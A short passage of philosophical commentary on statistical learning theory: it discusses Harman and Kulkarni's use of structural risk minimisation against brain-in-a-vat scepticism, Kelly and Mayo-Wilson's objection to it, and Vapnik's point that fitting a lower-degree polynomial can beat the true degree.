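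Harman and Kulkarni used structural risk minimisation against scepticism, arguing that it may give us reason to think that we are not brains in vats receiving a simulation of the world. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that a vat hypothesis predicts the same observations as the scientific hypothesis it imitates. Both therefore classify every instance in the same way and have the same error under every μ, so a theory about error cannot favour either. The argument depends on the extra assumption that all vat hypotheses are equally simple.

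Even when hypotheses make different predictions, the learner may know that the one that predicts most accurately is false. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson cite Vapnik's advice that a learner fitting a polynomial to a few noisy observations often does better with a degree lower than the true one, even if the learner knows the true degree.
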